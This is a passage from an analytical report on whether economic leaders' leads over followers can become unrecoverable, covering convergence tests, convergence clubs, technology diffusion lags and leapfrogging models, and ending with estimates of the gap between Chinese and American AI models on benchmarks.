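- Capital in the financial sense corresponds to saving. It pays for chips, staff and power, and a follower with few customers can still obtain it from investors or a government.
- Access to methods includes published research, open-weight models, and staff who move between companies. It determines how much a follower must discover for itself, and unlike the follower's own spending, it depends partly on what the leader chooses to keep secret.

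## Testing whether some followers are left behind for good

Conditional tests usually fit one growth equation to every country. If that equation is right, a poor country that matches a rich one in saving, schooling and institutions will eventually become as rich. But a country's long-run income may also depend on where it started, in which case a follower could match the leader in all these ways and still stay behind.

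### How one slope can hide two groups

In the hypothetical example below, countries A and B tend towards an income of $4,000 per person, while C and D tend towards $32,000. The figures exclude the growth that all four share.

| Country | Income per head at the start (dollars) | Income per head at the end (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 16,000 | 32,000 |
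| D | 64,000 | 32,000 |

C and D were on average eight times as rich as A and B at both the start and the end of the period, so all the convergence took place within the pairs. Even so, a straight line through all four countries has a slope of −0.31 over the period, which makes the poorer ones seem to be catching up, and the spread of incomes falls by 17 percent. Johnson and Papageorgiou credit a 1996 paper by Andrew Bernard and Steven Durlauf with showing that the slope can mislead in this way, and they note that the spread has the same weakness.

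Durlauf and Paul Johnson had looked for such groups in 1995 with a method called a regression tree. It splits the countries at some value of a variable, such as income or literacy, and fits a separate growth equation to each part. It picks the split that improves the fit most, then tries to split each part again. They used data on 98 countries from 1960 to 1985, and both initial income and literacy helped to separate the groups. Several equations fitted the data better than the single one that Mankiw, Romer and Weil had used. But Durlauf and Johnson cautioned that countries in different groups might only be at different stages of the same path. With only 25 years of data, it is hard to tell a country in a slow early stage from one that is stuck.

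Peter Phillips and Donggyu Sul developed a test that uses the whole history of incomes. They divide each country's log income by the average for all countries and calculate *H*, the variance of these relative incomes, for every year. If all countries are converging, *H* shrinks towards zero. The test estimates how fast it shrinks:

$$\log\frac{H_1}{H_t} - 2\log(\log t) = a + \gamma \log t + u_t$$

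Here *t* counts the years, *a* is a constant, *u* is an error term, and the second term on the left is a technical correction. If γ is 2 or more, income levels are converging, but if it is between 0 and 2, only growth rates are, so gaps in income can remain. Phillips and Sul found neither kind of convergence across 152 countries from 1970 to 2003. They then used an algorithm to search for groups of countries that passed the test separately, and found four such groups, or clubs, and a small set of diverging countries.

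Johnson and Papageorgiou consider the evidence for clubs strong, and most studies of this kind find between two and five. But different methods group countries differently. Phillips and Sul's clubs have different members from Durlauf and Johnson's, perhaps because the two studies cover different countries and years. This makes it hard to identify a particular country as trapped, even if clubs exist.

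### Transition matrices and twin peaks

In *Empirical Cross-Section Dynamics in Economic Growth*, Quah (1992) divided 118 countries into five groups by income relative to the world average, with boundaries at a quarter, a half, one and two times that average. He then counted how often countries moved from each group to each of the others between 1962 and 1985. A table of these frequencies is called a transition matrix.

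More than 90 percent of the countries in each group were still in it a year later, and those that moved went only to a neighbouring group. Over the full 23 years, more than half of the countries that began between a quarter and a half of the world average fell into the poorest group, and only 7 percent reached the world average. Of the countries that began above twice the average, 95 percent were still there at the end.

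Growth rates were much less stable than incomes. Eighteen countries started the period growing at least 4.5 percentage points faster than the world average. At the end, two of them were growing that fast and four were among the slowest. A follower's rapid growth in one year is therefore weak evidence that it will catch up, because catching up takes decades of fast growth.

If countries kept moving between income groups at the same rates, the share of countries in each group would eventually settle. Quah calculated these long-run shares and found many rich countries, many poor ones and few in between, a pattern economists call "twin peaks". He stressed that the pattern describes post-war tendencies and is not a forecast.

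The long-run shares are also very sensitive to small errors. If there were only two groups, and each year 1 percent of poor countries became rich and 1 percent of rich countries became poor, half of all countries would be rich in the long run. If 2 percent of poor countries became rich each year instead, two thirds would be. Kremer, Onatski and Stock, in *Searching for prosperity*, concluded that the data give only very imprecise estimates of Quah's long-run shares. They repeated the analysis with five-year steps, which fit the method's assumptions much better than one-year steps, and found that 72 percent of countries would end up in the top group.

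In any case, two peaks would not prove that there are two clubs. Countries can bunch together for a time while moving through the distribution, and taking logarithms of the same incomes can change the number of peaks. Quah's stronger finding is that countries seldom changed groups.

### When the pull of the leader is too weak

The theory of a point of no return depends on how a follower's ability to copy changes as it falls further behind. The classic model comes from Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*. In it, the follower's productivity grows at the rate

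$$g + c\left(\frac{T}{A} - 1\right)$$

where *T* is the leader's level, *A* the follower's, *g* the growth that the follower achieves by itself, and *c* its ability to copy. Both *g* and *c* rise with education. The copying model described earlier is the case in which *g* is zero.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, which they published in final form in 2005, compare this with a "logistic" model. There the follower grows at

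$$g + c\left(1 - \frac{A}{T}\right)$$

The two formulas give almost the same result when the follower is close behind, but they differ greatly at a distance. Suppose that *g* is 1 percent a year, *c* is 3 percent, and the leader grows by 5 percent:

| Leader's level divided by follower's | Follower's growth, Nelson–Phelps | Follower's growth, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 2.00% |
| 2.33 | 5.0% | 2.71% |
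| 4 | 10.0% | 3.25% |
| 10 | 28.0% | 3.70% |
| 100 | 298.0% | 3.97% |

In the Nelson–Phelps model, the gap widens until the leader is 7/3 times as productive as the follower. At that ratio the follower grows as fast as the leader, at 5 percent a year, since 1 + 3 × (7/3 − 1) = 5, and it stays about 17 years behind. In the logistic model, the follower can never grow faster than *g* + *c*, or 4 percent a year. In the long run, the ratio doubles about every 70 years, and the follower falls another year behind every five years.

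The logistic model is based on the idea that a follower may be unable to use methods designed for a much more advanced economy. The Nelson–Phelps model is hard to believe when the follower is very far behind, since no country has grown by 298 percent a year through copying. The pull in RAND's model is between those in the other two models.

With logistic copying, a leader that speeds up can leave a follower falling further behind forever, even if the follower gets no worse at research or copying. If the leader in the example grew by 3 percent, the ratio would settle at 3. At 3.9 percent it would settle at 30, and at 4 percent or more it would never settle. But if the follower's own research and its ability to copy sped up in the same proportion as the leader's growth, the ratio would stay at 3. So the danger to a follower comes from invention speeding up more than copying does.

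Benhabib and Spiegel tested whether the Nelson–Phelps or the logistic model better describes productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Their equation becomes the Nelson–Phelps model when one parameter is −1 and the logistic model when it is 1. Their main estimates of this parameter, 2.3 and 3.2, were too imprecise to rule out 1 but were above 0 at the 10 percent significance level, which favours the logistic model.

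From this, Benhabib and Spiegel calculated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than that of the United States. Twenty-seven countries were below this threshold, and 22 of them had fallen further behind by 1995. This is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because the threshold was estimated from the same countries and years, and they do not present it as a formal test. When they added controls for geography, life expectancy and openness to trade, the direct link between schooling and productivity growth was no longer statistically significant, but the catch-up term remained significant.

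Even if the threshold is real, most countries got past it. By 1995 it had risen to 1.95 years of schooling because Americans had become better educated, yet only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Benhabib and Spiegel conclude that most of the world is not in a permanent trap, at least in productivity. A follower that can escape by building schools is not trapped under the definition of an unrecoverable lead, however far behind it is.

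### How falling behind can weaken a follower

In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a follower that keeps up its schooling keeps its ability to copy. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, argue that this ability can decline as the frontier advances. Copying takes skill, because firms must adapt foreign technology to local conditions and much of the knowledge is not written down. These skills are harder to teach in a backward economy, where teachers know less about modern methods and laboratories are out of date, and the skills needed to understand the frontier keep increasing. Copying therefore becomes harder as a country falls further behind.

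Their model explains the great divergence of incomes since the nineteenth century by one event, the arrival of modern research and development (R&D). Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park in 1876, and universities, companies and governments later built whole networks of research. Only countries with enough skilled people could adopt the new method. Others continued with what Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes call "implementation", the practical work of adapting technology from elsewhere. In the long run, countries divide into three groups:

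| Group | What its countries do | Long-run growth | Position relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating | Conduct modern R&D | Same as the frontier | Near the frontier |
| Implementing | Adapt technology from elsewhere | Same as the frontier | Behind by a constant ratio, larger than before R&D |
| Stagnating | Adapt technology, but too slowly | Slower than the frontier | Ratio widens without limit |

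"Stagnating" countries still grow. Average income in Africa, the poorest region in Maddison's data, rose by 60 percent between 1950 and 1998, but the ratio of the richest region's average income to Africa's rose by 75 percent.

In the model, a country may also have only a limited time after the arrival of R&D to raise its skills enough to join the innovators. If it takes too long, it will remain in one of the lower groups even if it later adopts the leaders' policies and institutions. This is close to an unrecoverable lead, although a temporary effort much larger than the leaders' own might still move the country into a higher group.

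Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes contrast their account with that of the economist Robert Lucas, who expected the divergence to be temporary. In his view, countries begin modern growth at different times, and each can start whenever it adopts suitable policies. Both models produce widening gaps, so the history of such gaps doesn't favour either one. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes also built their model to reproduce that history, so its fit is little evidence that countries face a deadline for starting. Countries that started late are more informative. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes list several exceptions to poor countries' record of falling behind, including Botswana, China, Mauritius and the newly industrialised economies of East Asia. At least these countries could still start catching up in the second half of the twentieth century.

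### How long countries stay in the lowest group

Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, used Quah's method to find which kind of gap lasts longest. They compared countries with the United States in capital relative to output, human capital (an index based on schooling) and total factor productivity (TFP), using 1,097 five-year transitions between 1960 and 2015. For each measure, they divided countries into four groups and used the 1975 boundaries throughout, so a country could move up only by getting closer to the United States, not because others fell.

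The average time a country takes to leave a group follows directly from the chance of leaving. If the chance in each five-year step is *p*, the average number of steps is

$$p + 2p(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{p}$$

so the average time is 5/*p* years. Countries in the lowest group for TFP had an 11.4 percent chance of moving up in each step, and 5/0.114 is about 44 years. The last column of the table uses the same chances to calculate how many countries would still not have left after 50 years.

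| Lowest group for | Chance of leaving within five years | Mean time to leave | Not yet left after 50 years (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 31.0% | 16 years | 2% |
| Human capital | 15.9% | 32 years | 18% |
| TFP | 11.4% | 44 years | 30% |
| TFP, countries with below-median human capital | 6.3% | 79 years | 52% |
| TFP, countries with above-median human capital | 17.9% | 28 years | 14% |

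Poor countries thus acquired machines and schooling faster than they learned to use them well. Imam and Temple give the example of early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, which often stood idle because farmers lacked credit, fuel and repair shops. Countries that left the lowest group for TFP often fell back into it. Those in the next group up had an 18.5 percent chance of falling back within five years, slightly higher than their chance of moving up. The average time to get from the lowest group to the highest was 242 years.

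These times depend on the boundaries between groups. The lowest TFP group included every country below 65 percent of the American level, and so included countries that were far from destitute. The mean time to leave the lowest group falls to 28 years if countries are split into five equal-sized groups, and to eight years if the lowest boundary is set at 20 percent of the American level. So the lowest productivity levels were not especially hard to leave, but countries rarely approached the frontier.

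The mean time to leave also depends on the length of each step. It appears to rise from 44 years with five-year steps to about 60 with ten-year steps. Imam and Temple report a fall to 30, but that figure makes sense only if they counted each ten-year step as five years. They also say that no probability in the ten-year matrix differs by more than 0.041 from what two five-year steps imply, so the mean with ten-year steps must be between about 42 and 65 years.

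The difference between countries with high and low human capital is also less clear than the gap between 28 and 79 years suggests. Within the lowest group, countries with more human capital tended to start closer to the group's upper boundary. Once Imam and Temple controlled for exact starting productivity and income, human capital was no longer clearly linked to leaving the group. But productivity still grew about 0.4 percentage points a year faster over the next five years in countries whose human capital was higher by a tenth of the American level.

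Imam and Temple treat schooling as a sign of wider strengths, including management, finance, infrastructure and government, and do not claim that it caused this pattern. They also looked for a level of human capital at which mobility suddenly improves. Their best estimate was 68 percent of the American level, with a plausible range of 40 to 84 percent. They conclude that mobility improves gradually with human capital, with no evidence of a universal tipping point, which weakens the case for a precise threshold like Benhabib and Spiegel's.

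Imam and Temple apply the same reasoning to AI. AI can raise productivity at the frontier without helping poorer countries approach it, because access to a model spreads faster than the ability to reorganise a firm around it. To narrow the gap, AI would have to make it easier to learn and adapt technology where skills are scarcest. Mobile phones did something similar for fishermen in Kerala by letting them compare prices before choosing where to land their catch. In one scenario, AI helps countries throughout the distribution move up, and the mean time to leave the lowest group falls from 44 to 29 years. In another, AI mainly helps countries that already have stronger skills, and the mean time rises to 59 years. Imam and Temple chose these effects to illustrate the mechanism, so the scenarios do not show which outcome is more likely.

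### Permanent or slow to leave

A mean time to leave cannot show that a group is permanent, because the calculation assumes that every country in the group has the same chance of leaving and that all of them eventually leave. If half the countries instead had a 20 percent chance of leaving in each five-year step and the other half could never leave, 10 percent of the group would leave in the first step. The formula would then give a mean of 50 years for every country, including those that could never leave.

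One sign of such a mixture is that countries stay put over long periods more often than their short-term movements predict, because the mobile ones leave early and the immobile ones remain. Quah found this pattern when he compared 23 years of actual movement with the movement implied by his one-year steps. The corrected ten-year figure from Imam and Temple is consistent with this pattern. But data errors could also produce it. If errors move a country back and forth across a boundary, the short-term data will include several departures that never happened.

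Half a century of data is also too short to show that a country is trapped because it hasn't left the lowest group. If every country in that group had a 6.3 percent chance of leaving in each five-year step, about half of those that started there would not have left after 50 years. Mobility has also not clearly changed since poorer countries began to grow faster on average. Imam and Temple estimate that the mean time to leave the lowest group for TFP was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards, but the difference is not statistically significant.

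## Estimating how fast followers copy and when leaders are overtaken

Most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad. How close they come to the frontier depends on how soon they get new methods and how widely they use them. Economists have estimated both, and economic historians have studied the rarer cases in which a follower passed the leader.

### The advantages of starting late

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that latecomers to industrialisation do not simply repeat the leader's history. He agreed broadly with Karl Marx that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future, since Germany in the later nineteenth century had followed England's earlier path. But a latecomer can borrow methods that took the leader decades to develop, so it may industrialise in a sudden spurt and build large modern plants from the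 start. It may also need different institutions to pay for them. In Germany large banks financed much of heavy industry, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state did.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained followers' advantage by the age of their machines. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, a leader that replaces a 20-year-old machine, which was the best available when new, gains 20 years of progress, or about 49 percent. A follower's 20-year-old machine may have been 20 years out of date when it was installed, so replacing it with the newest model gains the follower 40 years of progress, or about 121 percent. The advantage shrinks as the follower modernises, because the machines it replaces are less out of date.

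Countries are seldom backward by accident, though, and whatever held them back in the past may also stop them from using the newest machines. Abramovitz called what a follower needs "social capability". It includes education, experience of running large firms, and banks and markets that can raise enough capital for such firms. A country has the most potential to catch up when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew exactly what social capability meant or how to measure it. This makes the idea hard to test, because we can always say afterwards that a country that failed to catch up lacked it.

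Abramovitz took the same sixteen industrial countries as Baumol, ranked them by output per hour, and compared the ranking with their later growth. The correlation would be −1 if less productive countries always grew faster than more productive ones. It was −0.59 from 1870 to 1913 and −0.92 from 1950 to 1979. Between 1938 and 1950, when war damaged many of the followers but not the United States, it was +0.48. The choice of countries exaggerates catch-up, as it did in Baumol's test, but it doesn't explain why catch-up was so much stronger after 1950. Abramovitz thought that western Europe and Japan had by then built up the skills to use a large backlog of American methods.

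### How long technologies took to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. They used data on 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology, on average, 45 years after its invention.

For most countries no record shows when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew over time. Use typically rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A country where the number of ships is still climbing steeply probably started later than one where it has levelled off. Their 2008 draft illustrates the method with steam and motor ships, whose invention it dates to 1788. It estimates that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Argentina's estimated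 adoption therefore came 80 years after the invention but only 55 years after adoption in the United States.

These adoption dates are rough. Japan had steamships well before 1901, and the model fits its record badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology in the draft, nearly a third implausibly placed adoption more than ten years before invention. The averages use only the two thirds that were both plausible and precise.

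The draft gives an average lag of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. Differences between technologies explain 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explain 18 percent. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another.

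Part of this acceleration comes from the data, which end in 2003. Because the draft dates the internet to 1983, it could not record an internet lag of more than 20 years, so any country that adopted the internet later is missing. Newer technologies also do not always spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the estimates to 31 technologies and found average lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. Both worked for decades before they were cheap enough to sell widely.

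### Having a technology and using it fully

A country can have a telephone exchange while most of its people are still unable to make a call. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country eventually uses it. They found that arrival lags in rich and poor countries had converged while intensity of use had diverged.

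Their 2017 draft covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. It compares 17 rich "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world, and adjusts for richer people buying more of everything. The table applies the draft's fitted trends to technologies invented at three dates.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries (derived) | Lag elsewhere (derived) | Use elsewhere as a share of Western use (derived) |
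|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in arrival times fell from 42 years to about three, while use relative to the Western level more than halved. The trend in use is much less regular than the trend in lags. Averaged over all countries, including rich ones, use was lowest for harvesters (24 percent of the Western level) and cars (27 percent), both more than a century old, and was 55 percent for personal computers. The gap in use was wider for most twentieth-century technologies than for the cotton spindles and steamships of the early Industrial Revolution.

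Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model to see how much of the divergence in income they could explain. In the model, Western income relative to income elsewhere rises by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was 3.9, so they attribute 75 percent of the divergence to the spread of technology. Dividing one factor by the other is an odd way to measure a share, because a model with no divergence would still account for 26 percent. On a logarithmic scale, where such a model would account for none, the share is still about 80 percent.

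Late arrival accounts for about half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence, and weaker use for the other half. In the twentieth century arrival lags shrank, which by itself would have brought incomes closer together. If use had not diverged, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why poorer countries use technologies less. Poor roads limit the use of cars, and scarce credit limits firms' purchases of machines, so the same obstacles may reduce both use and income.

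An earlier study of the same kind of data, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. This need not contradict Comin and Mestieri, because the earlier study followed each technology as it aged, whereas Comin and Mestieri compared old technologies with new ones. The gap between countries in computer use can shrink every year and still settle at a larger size than the gap in steamship use did.

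Fink and colleagues report that the gap in use between developing countries and advanced economies has begun to close for technologies invented after 1990. Their evidence comes from three generations of mobile network, whose use they measure by how many people live within range of a signal. By this measure, developing countries use 4G 35 percent more than advanced economies do. But the figure is a measure of access, since it includes people who live near a mast but cannot afford a phone. Where Fink and colleagues measured actual use, developing countries were still further behind on newer technologies than on older ones.

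Imam and Temple illustrate the difference between access and use with the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution. Farmers could buy the seed, but they had to learn when and how to plant it from their own harvests and their neighbours'.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan began to import Western technology on a large scale after the Meiji restoration of 1868, when a new government hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. It had been very late to adopt steamships, but Comin and Hobijn estimate that it adopted later nineteenth-century inventions about as fast as other industrial countries. It adopted twentieth-century inventions faster than most of those countries, and oxygen steelmaking five years sooner. Its income per head rose from 42 percent of the rich-country average in 1870 to 56 percent by 1920 and 126 percent by 1980.

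The path was less smooth when measured against the United States. The table shows income per head in Japan and Britain as a percentage of the American level. The figures up to 1979 use Maddison's estimates, as reproduced in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993). The 2026 figures come from *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* (Lee, 2026), which uses International Monetary Fund data. The two sets use different prices, so only large changes between 1979 and 2026 are meaningful.

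| Year | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 33% | 127% |
| 1950 | 18% | 65% |
| 1979 | 73% | 66% |
| 2026 | 63% | 72% |

Japan was poorer relative to the United States in 1950 than in 1870, partly because of the war, even though it had acquired most modern technologies in between. Its relative income then quadrupled in 29 years. According to Lee, it reached 86 percent of the American level by the early 1990s before it began to fall. Abramovitz's argument explains why a follower's growth slows as it runs out of methods to copy, but not why its relative income would fall. Japan's decline is partly due to ageing, which has reduced the share of its people who are of working age.

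South Korea started later and rose faster. By Maddison's estimates, its income per head rose from about a tenth of the American level in 1960 to nearly half by 1995. Comin and Hobijn studied it with Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan, where incomes grew by around 6 percent a year over the same period. These four economies had often been slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries. South Korean firms licensed foreign designs and learned to improve them. In 1983, for example, Samsung licensed a memory chip design from the American company Micron, and within about a decade it was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

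Copying was only part of South Korea's growth. The economists Alwyn Young and Chang-Tai Hsieh disagree sharply about Singapore, but their estimates for South Korea are close. Young estimates that total factor productivity grew 1.7 percent a year, and Hsieh estimates 1.5 percent. Most of the growth in income therefore came from more machines, schooling and work. Some of that growth probably also reflects borrowed technology, since new machines embody their designers' methods and statistics do not always record how much better they are than the old ones. By 2022 South Korea was roughly level with Japan, according to a chart from Forethought, and both were still well below the United States.

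China's income per head was about a twentieth of the American level when its market reforms began in 1978. Foreign companies then brought in much of its new technology, often through joint ventures with Chinese firms. Lee reports that China's income per head, adjusted for purchasing power, rose from 29.2 percent of the American level in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2026. At that rate the logarithmic gap would halve about every 29 years, and China would reach 58 percent of the American level around 2055.

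At market exchange rates, China's total output peaked at 76.6 percent of America's in 2021 and fell to 63.8 percent in 2025. China kept catching up in living standards but lost ground in total spending power, which matters more for buying foreign chips or equipping an army. Lee blames the decline on pandemic lockdowns, a property slump, the limits of export-led growth and American efforts to contain China.

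The United States has recently pulled away from most other rich countries too. Germany's income per head was 97 percent of the American level in 2011 and is now 81 percent. So countries with skilled workers and ready access to American technology can come close to the leader and then fall back. But Japan and South Korea each went from less than a fifth of the leader's income per head to more than half within about fifty years, so a lead of that size was not unrecoverable.

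### How Britain lost its lead

Britain's lead ended during a period for which economists have reasonable data. Abramovitz gives output per hour in Britain as a percentage of the American level:

| Year | British output per hour (United States = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1870 | 114 |
| 1890 | 100 |
| 1913 | 81 |

American productivity grew only about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than Britain's, but over 43 years this turned a 14 percent British lead into a 19 percent deficit. Britain's income per head still more than doubled between 1870 and 1950, while America's more than quadrupled.

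The American gain came only partly from better technology. Abramovitz warns that output per hour also reflects land and minerals, which the United States had in abundance. Australia led in 1870 mainly because it had so many natural resources for so few people. The United States also had a much larger home market than Britain, which made mass production profitable.

Germany overtook Britain in some new industries long before the average German worker was as productive as the average British one. Maddison's later estimates put German output per hour at about 60 percent of the British level in 1870 and 80 percent in 1913. By then German companies made most of the world's dyes, even though the chemist William Perkin had made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856.

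### When experience holds the leader back

Brezis and colleagues offer a model of why a leading country might pass over a technology that later makes its rival richer. In the model, two countries with equal workforces make food and manufactured goods. Workers get better at manufacturing with practice, though they learn less from each further year. This knowledge spreads freely among firms within a country but does not cross the border.

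Suppose people spend 60 percent of their income on manufactured goods, which only the leader makes, and 40 percent on food, which only the follower grows. The leader's workers then earn 1.5 times as much as the follower's. While the technology stays the same, the leader becomes ever more productive in manufacturing and the follower gets no practice in it. The wage ratio still stays at 1.5, because the leader's progress makes manufactured goods cheaper for everyone.

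Now a new way of making these goods appears. With equal experience it would be better than the old one, but nobody has any experience of it yet. The follower adopts it and the leader does not if

$$\frac{w_F}{w_L} < \frac{A_2(0)}{A_1(K)} < 1$$

where *w* is the wage in each country, *A*₁(*K*) the leader's productivity with the old technology after accumulating experience *K*, and *A*₂(0) the productivity of the new technology without experience. If a worker in the leading country makes 100 units with the old technology and would make 80 with the new one, firms there have no reason to change. The follower's firms pay two thirds of the leader's wage, so they can make goods more cheaply with the new technology as long as each worker makes at least 67 units. At 80 they enter the market. With practice their output per worker passes 100, and the follower takes the lead.

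The leader's firms would not switch even if they foresaw all this. Since knowledge spreads freely within the country, each firm would do better to keep using the old technology while others bore the expense of learning the new one. A government could solve this problem by subsidising early use of the new technology.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for a follower to leapfrog the leader: the wage gap between them must be large, the new technology must seem worse at first to experienced producers, skill in the old technology must be of little use in the new one, and the new technology must eventually prove much more productive. If the new technology is better from the start, or if the leader's experience carries over, the leader's firms adopt it too and the lead survives. A leader could also keep its old factories running while it develops the new technology, if a firm or the government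 can collect enough of the later benefit to justify the early losses.

The Dutch Republic fits this account fairly well. In 1700 its income per head was about 1.5 times Britain's, and its wages were still higher when Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. Its merchants did well from shipping, banking and trade, so they had little reason to take up cotton spinning. By 1820 Britain was richer. The United States fits less well because its wages were generally higher than Britain's in the nineteenth century, although the model's two countries are named Britain and the United States. Germany, where wages were lower than in Britain, fits better.

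The model does not predict when a leader will fall, because the new technology comes from outside the model. In 1993, Brezis and colleagues suggested that Japan might be about to overtake the United States, just as Japan's relative income was starting to decline. In the model, until a suitable technology appears, the follower's firms cannot profitably enter manufacturing, and the leader's productivity advantage keeps growing. Such a lead is unrecoverable through the market alone by the definition used here, since only an outside shock ends it. It may still last no longer than the technology it rests on.

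Companies differ from countries because they can keep much of what they learn. Brezis and colleagues contrast their model with research on monopolists, who may hesitate to develop a product that would replace one they already sell at a profit. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist that knew exactly what research would yield would still innovate first, to keep rivals out. Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that when the outcome is uncertain, the monopolist may put in less effort than its challengers. A leading AI developer is closer to these monopolists than to the leading country in the model. It can assign some of its researchers and chips to a new method while still selling systems built with the old one, and it keeps the benefit if the new method works. A follower could still overtake it if the leader misjudged the method or spent too little on it to protect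 existing sales.

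## Measuring the gap at the AI frontier

AI developers release new models every few weeks, and outside testers often score them within days. Leads in AI are therefore easier to track than economic leads between countries, but measurements of them differ. Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from just over one month to nine months behind the best American ones.

### How testers put models on one scale

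The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, both combine many benchmarks with item response theory, a method developed for school exams. It assumes that the probability *p* of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\delta)}}$$

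where θ (theta) is the model's capability, δ the difficulty, and *a* how steeply success rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half of the time. CAISI (2026) sets *a* to 1 for every task. The ECI, as scaling01 explains, has a separate difficulty and steepness for each benchmark. In both cases a statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce all the results, so models can share a scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

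On CAISI's scale, a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of success. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half of the time. CAISI converted this gap into months by finding the older American model whose score was closest to V4 Pro's. That model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

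### The published estimates

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made the same kind of comparison for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, gives an overall judgement in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Other sources express the gap as a percentage of a score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gives a later figure that appears to continue the series. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible longer lag and links it to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation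 (training a model on another model's outputs).

| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | Average, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
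| Stanford | User ratings of Chinese and American models | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| ChinaTechNews | Chinese and American performance | June 2026 | 6% |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
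| CFR | China and the United States overall | July 2026 | 6–8 months |
| China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Ahmed's nine months is the upper end of what may happen, so it does not show that the lag had already grown by November.

### Why the estimates disagree

The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 averaged 98 percent on three mathematics competitions and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 96 percent. On three harder tests, which covered hacking, rewriting software in another programming language and abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 76 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 41 percent. DeepSeek's average was therefore 2 percent lower than GPT-5.5's on the mathematics competitions and 46 percent lower on the harder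 tests.

The ceiling on test scores can also shrink a percentage gap over time. Suppose the leader solves 90 percent of tasks and the follower 80 percent, and a year later they solve 98 and 96 percent. The gap has fallen from 11 percent to 2 percent, but the follower still fails twice as often as the leader, and by the formula above the difference in capability has barely changed. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence averaged 10 to 15 percent in the year before June 2026, and the ceiling may explain part of its later fall.

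User ratings measure which answers people prefer, and most people do not ask questions that only the best model can answer. If the ratings behind Stanford's figure are around 1,500, as on the best-known leaderboard, 2.7 percent is about 40 points. On the usual rating scale, a 40-point lead means that users prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons. The models could still differ greatly on hard tasks.

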